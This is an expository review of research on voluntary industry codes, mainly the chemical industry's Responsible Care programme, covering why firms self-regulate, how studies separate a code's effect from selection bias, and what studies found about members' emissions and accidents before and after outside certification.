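# Industry self-regulatory codes: whether they change what firms do, and how AI developers' commitments compare

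## What an industry code is and how its effect can be measured

An industry code is a set of rules of conduct that firms in an industry adopt together without being legally required to. A trade association, which lobbies for an industry and provides services to its firms, usually drafts the rules. A firm joins by signing the code or by belonging to an association that requires its members to follow it. Chemical manufacturers, ski resorts, forestry companies and drug makers have written codes.

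Businesses have regulated themselves in some form for several centuries, according to *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a book on voluntary schemes for reducing pollution by the political scientists Prakash and Potoski. Such schemes spread around the world in the 1990s, after critics had spent a decade attacking conventional regulation as rigid and costly. Some did little except improve their members' publicity, and much of the research on codes is about which ones did more, and why.

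A state can punish any firm within its borders, but an industry association can enforce its code only against its members, and a member that objects to the discipline can resign. A code also differs from a firm's private policy, which the firm can rewrite without consulting anybody. The frontier safety frameworks of AI developers are private policies in this sense. They set out which model capabilities a developer regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, argue that a collective code can earn more trust than one firm's promise, because common rules may be harder to change.

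Governments also run voluntary programmes and, unlike industry associations, can offer members lighter regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 Program, a scheme for cutting toxic emissions, and promised them no special treatment. Research cited by Potoski and Prakash found that inspection rates nevertheless fell by 6.6% for participating firms and rose by 8% for the others. However, Nash found that the government programmes offering the most regulatory relief tend to have the fewest members.

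### Why firms write codes together

Firms in the same industry share a reputation. Outsiders seldom know which factories are safe, so an accident at one company damages the reputation of the rest. The 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, hurt chemical makers with no connection to the plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that, in industry polls, the American public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, apart from people living within a few miles of a chemical facility. Share prices also fell at companies with related operations after each successive accident in the industry, according to *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, a Tuck School of Business account of King's research.

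Researchers call this shared standing a reputation commons, by analogy with a fishery or pasture that many people use and nobody owns. The analogy fails in one important way, because a chemical company doesn't depend on a clean river as fishermen depend on fish. Fishermen at Port Lincoln in South Australia could gain only by looking after the fish, and they ended up with a healthier fishery and higher profits after agreeing to catch less, as King relates in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. A chemical company's pollution hurts it only when people think worse of the industry, so its association can try to change public opinion without reducing the pollution, as King and Lenox observe.

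Fear of regulation is the other common motive. Nash notes that associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. These are also the industries that legislators are most likely to target. An association that can show its members policing themselves weakens the case for a new law. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the American chemical association used real environmental improvements to discourage rules that would have raised the industry's costs. A code adopted for selfish reasons may still work, since the association may have to deliver some improvement to keep legislators away.

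When a code improves an industry's reputation or helps prevent a new law, every firm benefits, including those that didn't sign. Firms that enjoy this benefit without contributing to the effort are free riding, and if every firm did so, there would be no codes. The usual explanation for why codes exist is the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that a collective effort can survive when a few participants have so much at stake that they will do more than their share. King and Lenox expected this of DuPont, and more generally of large, well-known firms that concentrate on chemicals. General Electric also had a big chemical business, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

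### How a code might work without penalties, and why it might not

Getting firms to join a code is easier than making it work. Outsiders cannot easily observe how a company manages its waste or safety, so a code can fail in several ways after firms have signed it.

Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join because membership hides how they differ from good ones. Before a code exists, firms respond to public pressure differently, and an attentive outsider can learn something from the differences. Once every firm follows the same published practices, those differences are hidden by what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership then works as a kind of insurance, because a firm sued after an accident can cite the code as evidence that it was not negligent. This protection is most useful to the firms with the most to fear from an accident.

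Moral hazard arises after a firm joins a code, because a member that already has the credit for joining can reduce its effort if nobody can observe or punish it. Symbolic adoption is a related but milder problem, in which a firm signs the code and creates the paperwork but does not change its practice. This is not necessarily deceitful, since managers may sincerely believe that the new manual has changed something.

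Some sociologists and organisation theorists argue that, despite these dangers, a code can change conduct even if the association never fines or expels anyone. King and Lenox sort these arguments into coercive, normative and mimetic channels.

- **Informal pressure** (coercive). The association can publish the names of laggards, or show a roomful of chief executives how their companies rank. Embarrassment before one's peers costs something even when no rule attaches a price to it.
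- **New norms** (normative). The wording of a code can alter what managers take their job to include. A manufacturer that once thought its responsibility ended at the factory fence may come to feel answerable for what happens to its products after customers buy them.
- **Copying good practice** (mimetic). Members meet, compare methods and take home what works, and the text of the code can serve as a manual. This channel needs no altruism, but for the same reason it carries only those improvements that also pay for the firm making them.

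Many economists reply that none of this will hold without explicit penalties. Shaming requires somebody to know who is lagging, and a firm whose profits depend on shirking can attend workshops without changing what it does. They argue that an association needs a club sanction, a penalty that members impose on one of their own, such as a fine, suspension or expulsion. This is difficult partly because antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, limits how far firms can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. King and Lenox therefore suggest that the penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", meaning a regulator, an independent certifier, or a press and campaign groups with good enough data to expose a bad performer.

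The dispute can be tested because the two camps make different predictions. If the informal channels work, members should improve faster than comparable firms that stayed out. If adverse selection and moral hazard outweigh them, members should do no better than those firms, and possibly worse, because membership reduces the pressure on them to improve.

### Codes as clubs

Prakash and Potoski treat a code as a club in the economist's sense, an idea that goes back to a 1965 article by James Buchanan. Many people can use a club good, such as a toll bridge, at once without using it up, but the owner can exclude those who have not paid. Clean air is a public good because nobody can keep a neighbour from breathing it, so firms have little reason to spend money on it. A code gives them a reason by offering a club good in return. Members produce cleaner air or run safer plants, and only they can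 use the code's good name with customers, regulators and neighbours.

In this theory, strict standards make a code's name worth more but drive away firms for which the benefit would not cover the cost of complying. Lax standards attract more members but achieve little per member, though Potoski and Prakash point out that a lax code with many members can still reduce total pollution by more than a strict one with few. A widely used name is also easier to recognise, but it no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm carries it.

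A code's name is worth something only while members keep their promises. Prakash and Potoski grade codes by their "swords", the mechanisms that stop members from shirking. Outside audits check whether members follow the rules. Public disclosure of the audit results lets customers and campaigners act on them. Sanctions by the sponsor give members a reason to comply even if nobody outside is paying attention. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) applies the label "weak sword" to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, even though firms commonly hire outside auditors to certify that they meet it. An audit does less to prevent shirking than it may appear to when its results stay private and no serious penalty backs it.

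A code can have demanding rules but weak enforcement, or the reverse. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares more than 400 programmes worldwide, points out that loose monitoring lets firms shirk even where the standards are demanding. Some firms also fall short without meaning to. A small company that signed because a large customer insisted may lack the staff or knowledge to comply, and training will help it comply more than a fine would.

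The theory also depends on how outsiders respond to a code. Customers are also tempted to free ride, leaving others to pay extra for the well-behaved firm's product. Investors may punish a company for staying out of a code without rewarding it for joining. An association that has built a reputation for strictness can quietly relax its rules afterwards, which gives outsiders a reason not to trust it from the start. Potoski and Prakash conclude that no single design suits every industry. That is sensible, but it makes the club theory hard to test in general, so the evidence has to come from particular codes. Any code's failure can be blamed on the wrong design for its setting.

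### Measuring what a code changed

Associations tend to report how many members have put the code into practice, often based on self-assessment, meaning each member's own report on whether it complies. These figures measure paperwork, but what matters, as Potoski and Prakash write in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, is whether joining improves members' performance beyond what they would otherwise have achieved. Some improvement would have happened anyway, because firms replace old equipment, laws tighten, and cutting waste often saves money.

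Suppose, as an invented example, that the members of a code emitted 100 tonnes of a pollutant in the year before it began and 70 tonnes five years later. Their association accurately announces a 30% reduction. Over the same period, similar firms outside the code went from 100 tonnes to 60. These firms are the comparison group, and their record shows what members would probably have done without the code. The members' reduction was 10 percentage points smaller, so the code may have failed even though their emissions fell.

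Much now hangs on the word "similar". Selection bias is the error that arises when the firms that join differ from those that do not in ways that also affect the outcome, and firms do not join codes at random. Suppose the members in the example were older companies that had already made the cheap reductions before the code began, so that without it they would have got down only to 75. The code then helped them, by 5 tonnes. The gap of 10 between members and non-members is the sum of that true effect and the bias:

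(70 − 60) = (70 − 75) + (75 − 60), or +10 = −5 + 15

The bias of 15 outweighs the real improvement, so the code appears to have made things worse. The bias can also run the other way. If the members were the dirtiest plants and still had the easiest savings to make, they might have reached 50 without the code, which would then have added 20 tonnes, although the comparison shows only 10. Nobody can observe what level the members would have reached without the code, whether 75 or 50. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, name this as the central obstacle to judging such schemes without a randomised experiment. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) add a related concern that a programme may be credited with reductions that firms already expected to make.

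Researchers have several ways of narrowing the gap between the comparison they can make and the one they want.

- **A before-and-after comparison with a comparison group** measures both groups before the code and again afterwards, and subtracts the non-members' change from the members' change. A constant difference in level drops out, so members that went from 120 to 90 would still come out 10 points worse than non-members that went from 100 to 60. The method misleads if the two groups were already on different paths, which is why researchers look at the years before the code as well.
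- **A fixed-effects model** gives every firm or plant its own baseline and looks at how each departs from it over time, which removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays the same. It can learn about membership only from firms that join or leave during the period. As King and Lenox explain, a firm that belonged throughout contributes nothing to the estimate.
- **An instrumental variable** is something that pushes firms towards joining but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose an association holds recruiting meetings in towns it picks by lot, 60% of nearby firms join against 20% elsewhere, and emissions near the meetings end up 2 points lower on average; dividing 2 by the 0.4 difference in joining gives an effect of 5 points for the firms that the meetings brought in. The answer is only as good as the assumption that the meetings changed emissions solely by changing who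 joined, and the data cannot fully prove that.

Each of these methods needs data on firms' conduct from a source other than the code's sponsor. American factories have had to report toxic releases to the EPA since 1987, which is a large part of why so much of this research concerns American pollution. King and Lenox warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* attributes the tendency to overstate what voluntary programmes achieve to a combination of poor data, doubtful credibility and self-selection.

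A code may also change the firms outside it, which can distort the comparison even when the data are good. Non-members may copy the published practices without paying for certification, or campaigners may turn their attention to firms that have not signed. If such pressure had pushed the non-members in the example down to 60 when they would otherwise have stopped at 75, the code would have cut pollution among both members and non-members, but the comparison would still show members lagging by 10.

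## Responsible Care when members graded themselves, 1989–2001

In 1984 about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. At least 3,000 people died and some 200,000 were injured, according to Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report on chemical industry self-regulation for Australia's Criminology Research Council. Earlier accidents, such as the 1976 release of dioxin over the countryside around Seveso, Italy, had also hurt the industry's standing. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%, according to trade association figures that King and Lenox quote. In one 1990 poll only the tobacco industry scored lower for public acceptability.

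The industry responded with a code called Responsible Care, which began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants judged Dow on its own record, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), a case study of the Canadian programme, describes how Dow and several other companies concluded that they had to act together. The Canadian association had written a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions in 1979. Several companies balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as the standard of reasonable care after an accident. After Bhopal and another bad opinion poll, the association made signing a condition of membership.

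American companies adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 through the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which later became the American Chemistry Council. A few sulphuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. When King and Lenox wrote, it had about 180 members, which together made most of the country's chemicals by volume. Members had to adopt the code or leave the association and lose its other services.

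### What members promised

Members accepted ten guiding principles, most of them broad, such as responding to neighbours' concerns, reporting hazards promptly and helping to clear up problems left by past waste disposal. Six codes turned the principles into more than 100 management practices. The Pollution Prevention, Process Safety, and Employee Health and Safety codes covered the running of plants. Distribution and Product Stewardship covered dealings with suppliers and customers, and Community Awareness and Emergency Response covered relations with people living nearby.

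The codes specified activities and staff rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and ranked the methods, with cuts at the source first, recycling second and treatment third, but it set no reduction target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

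Each year, every company assessed its own progress in putting the codes into practice and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, which did not require an outside check. Companies "move at the pace that's right for them", according to a CMA publication, as long as they report continued progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had recently begun to contact companies that seemed slow and offer them help, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently acted against the code, but it had expelled none for this.

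Members could still put pressure on one another, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which they could discuss problems and compare methods. Responsible Care is therefore a good test of whether informal pressure, new norms and copying can change conduct without outside checks or penalties from the association. Ordinary environmental and safety law still applied to both members and non-members.

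### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox's 2000 study used the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of factories' toxic emissions. A factory must report to it if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000. The data for 1987 to 1996 covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

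King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. Total pounds would have been misleading, because the register includes both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and food colouring. Each chemical's weight was one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that federal rules require a company to report. Arsenic has a threshold of one pound, so its weight is 1, while isopropyl alcohol has a threshold of 5,000 pounds and a weight of 0.0002. A plant that released 100 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 100 + 10 = 110.

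Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox allowed for this by calculating, for each narrow branch of the industry in each year, the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

They put the result on a common scale, so that a positive score means a plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next. The register doesn't record how much a plant produces, so they measured size by number of employees. They had employee counts only for 1996 and estimated the earlier ones, mostly from the yearly changes in production that plants reported.

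In 1990, Responsible Care members were larger than other chemical firms, concentrated more heavily on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students at New York University which companies or brands they recognised. Members were also dirtier, because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because their plants emitted more than similar plants elsewhere. This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems, because most of the founding members had joined a trade association before it had a code, so their record in 1990 cannot show that the code attracted them. Firms that joined after 1990 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but they resembled the existing members, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones leaving.

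From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main model, which controls for size, fame, branch of industry and starting level of emissions. A member firm's score improved by 0.045 less per year, about a ninth of the usual variation in yearly improvement. For individual facilities, the gap was 0.021. Gaps this clear would rarely arise by chance.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which here relied on only a few joiners and leavers. The estimated gap widened to 0.070 for firms, though that estimate was imprecise, and shrank to 0.009 for facilities. They concluded that the result "suggests caution in strongly asserting a negative influence".

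A further comparison brought in the years before the code existed. King and Lenox estimated how much the yearly rate of emission cuts changed after 1990, using CMA membership to sort firms in the earlier years. Their estimates give these changes, in percentage points a year:

| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, main model | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 |
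| Facilities, main model | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Facilities, fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Non-members' improvement sped up by 7 to 11 points more than members', and the difference was statistically significant in all four rows. The difference remained with fixed effects because a firm that was a member throughout still contributes to a comparison of the years before and after 1990. King and Lenox concluded that members improved no faster than they had before the code. That fits the figures for firms better than those for facilities, where members also sped up, but by less. The weakness is that the register began in 1987, which leaves only three years to check whether the two groups were on similar paths before the code.

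King and Lenox suggest that the code may have led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps because outsiders turned their attention to companies that had not signed. Their data cannot confirm this, and tighter laws or rising waste costs could also have pushed non-members to improve.

The study's conclusions were narrower than people often suggest when they cite it. The researchers concluded that members did not improve faster than non-members, and they rated the stronger proposition, that members improved less, as only "weakly supported". They did not claim that Responsible Care caused pollution to rise, and weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. They also noted that members might have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported more carefully or needed fewer workers to produce the same output. If so, members would have had less real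 pollution to cut, which might partly explain their slower progress. The study measured only toxic emissions, so it could not show whether members had become better at preventing accidents or handling products safely.

### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that it is hard to draw conclusions from King and Lenox's results because the main model does not correct for selection bias. That bias could run in either direction, since companies may have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, or because they were about to cut it anyway.

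The fixed-effects model corrects some of this bias, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that too few plants contribute to its estimate, and they distrust the production figures used to estimate plant size. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should report a ratio of 0.8, but some plants might enter 8 or 80. Such errors tend to push an estimated effect towards zero, so the model might have found no effect even if the code had one. These objections matter less for the comparison with the years before 1990, where the gap stayed significant with fixed effects.

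Their own answer was to use instrumental variables, which were available because a company joins as a whole while each of its plants pollutes separately. If local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow would find it cheaper to meet the code's requirements and would be more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their owners join for such reasons, the code is the likely cause.

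For companies with several plants, the instruments were therefore characteristics of the company's other plants. The draft lists the share of those plants' emissions that federal air rules already covered, how polluting their branches of industry were, and what the neighbourhoods around them were like. Some companies had only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

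The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Members' pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of the plant, was 15.1% higher. The sample as a whole was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of membership equals about four years of lost progress.

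The reliability of the 15.9% estimate depends on the instruments. The reasoning about New Jersey and Louisiana fails if Dow's engineers apply at the second plant what they learned at the first, because local pressure on one plant would then reduce pollution at both. Past membership of the association is a more doubtful instrument, because companies that had joined a lobbying group years earlier may have differed from others in lasting ways that also affected their emissions. Statistical checks in the draft found no conflict among the instruments, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accept that no test can prove an instrument valid. The draft covered fewer plants and used slightly different instruments, and its average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The finding that members did no better than non-members is therefore more secure than the finding that they did 15.9% worse.

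Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) also found that members' plants had higher emissions than non-members' plants, which they regard as confirming the result for the programme's early years.

The average may also hide differences between plants. In the draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had a worse effect on cleaner plants than on dirty ones, and they suggest that some of the dirtiest plants may have learned from better-run companies. By contrast, a 1995 study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox, found that Responsible Care had most influence on companies that already had an environmental programme. Sixteen facilities are too few to settle the matter, and the larger study had data on emissions but not on what managers learned.

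### Members had fewer accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied whether the code reduced the kind of accidents that had led to its creation. They combined the pollution register with accident records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 between 1988 and 2001 at 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms.

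Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. These rates are not adjusted for how dangerous the plants were to begin with. Companies with hazardous plants may have been more likely to belong, so members could have had more accidents than non-members even if the code made them safer.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used one instrument, the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules required plants to control these pollutants with the best available equipment, whether or not their owners had signed the code. A company that already had to make those cuts could meet the code's pollution requirements at little extra cost and gain good publicity by joining. In their data, such companies did join more often.

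For the method to work, the air rules must not have affected accidents directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three reasons to think they did not:

- The equipment is different. Companies control hazardous air pollutants by burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, whereas they prevent accidents by fitting guards, watching for a build-up of pressure and keeping flammable liquids away from sources of ignition.
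- Separate agencies with little coordination regulate emissions and workplace safety.
- Long-term exposure to toxic gas causes illness many years later, so cutting it would hardly affect the deaths and hospital admissions that OSHA counts as accidents.

The argument is reasonable, but a company that rebuilds part of a plant to satisfy the air rules may replace old pipes and valves at the same time. The study would then credit the code with some safety gains that came from the rules.

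Using this instrument, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents at members' plants by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. They estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86%, in accidents that arose from failures in chemical processes or involved violations related to the code. They found no statistically clear effect on fatal accidents.

These estimates are imprecise, with both reductions significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. They are also inconsistent, because the estimated reduction in process and code-related accidents is nearly twice the reduction in all accidents, which include them. The larger estimates also imply that, without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate that non-members actually had. Members' plants may have been more dangerous, but that is a large difference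 to infer when nobody could observe those plants without the code.

A second method, propensity score matching, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. It compares each member's plant with non-members' plants that were about equally likely to belong, judging by their recorded characteristics. It needs no instrument, but it cannot correct for anything missing from the records. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that even this smaller effect saved $180 million a year. That is consistent with about seven fewer accidents a year across 1,037 member plants, with $26 million of property damage avoided per accident.

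The two methods disagree by a factor of more than four about the size of the effect but agree on its direction. Because they rely on different assumptions, their agreement is some evidence that the effect is real. Responsible Care probably made members' plants somewhat safer, and the 69% is best treated as an upper estimate. The question had practical importance by then, because the national commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico had recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran noted that nobody had yet produced evidence that the programme reduced accidents.

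### Why the code might reduce accidents but not pollution

A company whose plant explodes bears much of the cost through lost equipment and production, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Accidents cost the American chemical industry between $3 billion and $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. Toxic emissions mostly harm people living near the plant, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the register. A company that cut those emissions would often spend money and gain little.

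Improving safety and cutting emissions also differ in cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can make a plant safer by giving safety closer attention, and that workers will cooperate because their own lives are at risk. Cutting emissions usually means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. Responsible Care was better suited to increasing attention than to funding equipment. Chief executives had to sign the annual report, plants had to audit their own safety, and the heads of leading companies pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings.

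Attention alone cannot explain the difference, because executives signed for the pollution code as well as the safety codes. Attention combined with private benefit explains it better. Reminding a manager may be enough to get a company to do something that also saves it money, but is unlikely to make it spend money to benefit its neighbours.

A simpler possibility is that managers took safety more seriously because the industry had adopted the code after Bhopal. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a caveat to their pollution study, which looked at only one of the six codes. Accidents are also easy to trace to a particular company, as Gunningham observes, so members had a strong shared interest in preventing them. Emissions are less dramatic, although the federal register had made them public too. Existing studies cannot separate these reasons from the financial one, because preventing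 accidents served all of them. The financial explanation would look stronger if a study found that members cut emissions of chemicals worth keeping faster than other companies did, but cut emissions of worthless by-products no faster.

None of these accounts explains why membership would make pollution worse, as the 15.9% estimate implies. A company with no financial reason to cut emissions should behave like companies outside the code. For pollution to rise, membership must also have removed some pressure that was limiting it. Regulators may have paid less attention to members, or managers may have treated the reputation they gained by joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say that their results are consistent with both explanations, but that they did not design the study to distinguish between them. If the true effect on pollution was close to zero, as in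 their draft, there is no increase to explain.

Differences in reporting could account for part of the result on pollution, because a member that began to measure its emissions more thoroughly after joining would appear to pollute more. This explanation works only if members' reporting became more thorough over time. Members that had always reported more thoroughly would appear to pollute more in every year, but not to improve more slowly. Data on deaths and hospital admissions are less prone to this kind of error.

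Givel (2007), in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, drew on previously confidential documents from the association. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise him, he argued that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The industry almost certainly wanted to avoid new laws, and the Canadian association said openly that it hoped voluntary action would forestall them. Gunningham agrees that the code was partly meant to reduce demands for stricter rules, but he also found some evidence that executives had come to believe they could not improve the industry's image without changing its conduct.

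Whatever the association's motives, the accident study suggests that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies, a difference that publicity alone should not have produced. The pollution results fit Givel's account better. The industry could advertise the pollution code without setting any target, and no outsider checked what members did about it.

### Other countries and the industry's reply

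Responsible Care had spread to 45 countries by 2000, and the *Responsible Care Management Framework* (2025) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, counts 64 associations in nearly 70 economies. National programmes differ a good deal. In many countries a company can belong to the association without adopting the code. The Canadian association was stricter than the American one in the 1990s. It required members to publish their emissions from 1993, introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave for not doing the required work with the public.

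Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues warn against crediting all of this to the code. Over the same years the government made companies report their releases, ran its own voluntary programme to cut toxic emissions, and set legal limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both members and outsiders told the researchers that the code had helped ensure that every member made cuts, not only the leaders. That is plausible, but it rests on the opinions of people who knew the industry. A comparison group would be hard to find, since the association's members had more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity.

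Australia's chemical industry association covered about 85% of the industry by volume in the early 1990s but only about 40% of the companies. Gunningham thought the large multinationals had good reason to make the code work, because an accident anywhere would hurt them. Smaller companies had less of a reputation to protect, and companies of all sizes faced pressure for short-term profit. He concluded that the programme needed government involvement and several kinds of outside oversight.

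Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash (2019), in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, studied how Responsible Care spread between countries and found that pressure from importing countries helped it spread. This helps explain why chemical companies in an exporting country would sign up, but the study does not measure whether they then pollute less or have fewer accidents.

The American association had long argued that self-regulation could cut pollution at a lower cost to companies and society than government rules could. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this among the reasons the association gave for creating Responsible Care. Even if self-regulation does cost less, it helps only when members make cuts they would not have made anyway, and the American studies found no sign that they did.

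Lenox called his findings "a black eye for the chemical industry". Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied in an e-mail quoted in the student newspaper Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He did not dispute the numbers, but pointed out that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the newspaper that her company believed in the programme's goals, but she could not give details of how it complied.

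Yosie's more substantial point was that the programme had changed. In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Some industry leaders had been admitting since the late 1990s that the results were disappointing, and the association was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox published. Their findings and those of the two 2013 studies therefore describe the programme when members still graded themselves.

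## What outside auditors changed: Responsible Care after 2005, ISO 14001 and an experiment in Gujarat

While Responsible Care members graded themselves, outsiders could learn little from them. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, called 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the code obliged companies to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an early version of a study of accidents. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review of companies' procedures by people from other member companies. The reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or record emissions. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

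The code had also lost much of its purpose because government rules had come to cover most of its activities. The share covered rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to figures quoted in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft study of emissions by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Companies that had adopted every practice had nothing further to aim for, and some began to distance themselves from the programme.

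### What the certifiers checked

In June 2002 the association decided that every member must pass an outside audit. Members had to start obtaining certificates in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. Independent, accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

These firms audited management systems. A member had to show that it set goals on matters such as pollution, safety and security, acted on them, checked the results and corrected what had gone wrong. It also had to show progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions or accidents. A plant that polluted more than its competitors could therefore pass if its company had set goals and was working towards them. The association also required members to publish environmental data on its website, which gave outsiders more evidence than a chief executive's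 signature.

Companies could get a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one called RC14001, which combined it with the international environmental standard ISO 14001 in a single audit. Firms seeking ISO 14001 certificates choose and pay their own auditors, so members that took the combined certificate would have done the same. Members certified for Responsible Care alone very probably did too.

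### Emissions after certification

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 American chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions after 2005 at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants, and used instrumental variables to correct for which companies had joined. On average, they could not distinguish certification's effect on emissions from zero, and this held across a range of models.

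Their 2013 draft, which used 935 plants, shows more clearly how much this result leaves open. Before certification, the average member's plant released 96,000 more pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year than the average non-member's plant. Afterwards the gap was 38,000 pounds. That narrowing doesn't by itself show that the auditors succeeded, because emissions fell by about 46% at a typical member's plant and about 50% at a typical non-member's plant. Members' plants polluted more to begin with, so a similar percentage cut removed more pounds.

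The percentage measure is the better guide to whether certification made companies try harder. After allowing for lasting differences between plants and for the general decline in emissions, Vidovic and colleagues estimated that certification raised members' emissions by about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 12% cut to a 26% rise, which rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. Measured in pounds, the same model gave a reduction of about 27,600 pounds per plant, roughly a seventh of what members' plants had released before. That estimate was significant only at the 10% level and weakened further when they let the effect vary from year to year.

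Certification may have taken time to work. Between 2005 and 2009, members' emissions fell by about a fifth relative to non-members', and they stayed at about that relative level in 2010. By then most members had been through at least one audit, and the second round was under way. But a deep recession began in the same period, and if it reduced output more at members' large plants than elsewhere, members' emissions would have fallen relative to non-members' even without audits.

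The design of the study may also have hidden some of the effect. It treated every member as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to get certified. It had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, so the researchers assumed that companies that were members in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout. They also left out plants that moved between the two groups, so if the prospect of an audit drove some poor performers out of the association, the estimates would not include that effect.

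Correcting for selection was also difficult. One instrumental-variable estimate in the draft put the effect in 2005 at a cut of 7 million pounds per plant, when the average member's plant released about 162,000 pounds a year. That estimate is impossible, which shows that the instruments contained too little information to correct for selection. The conclusion that certification did little therefore depends mainly on the comparison over time.

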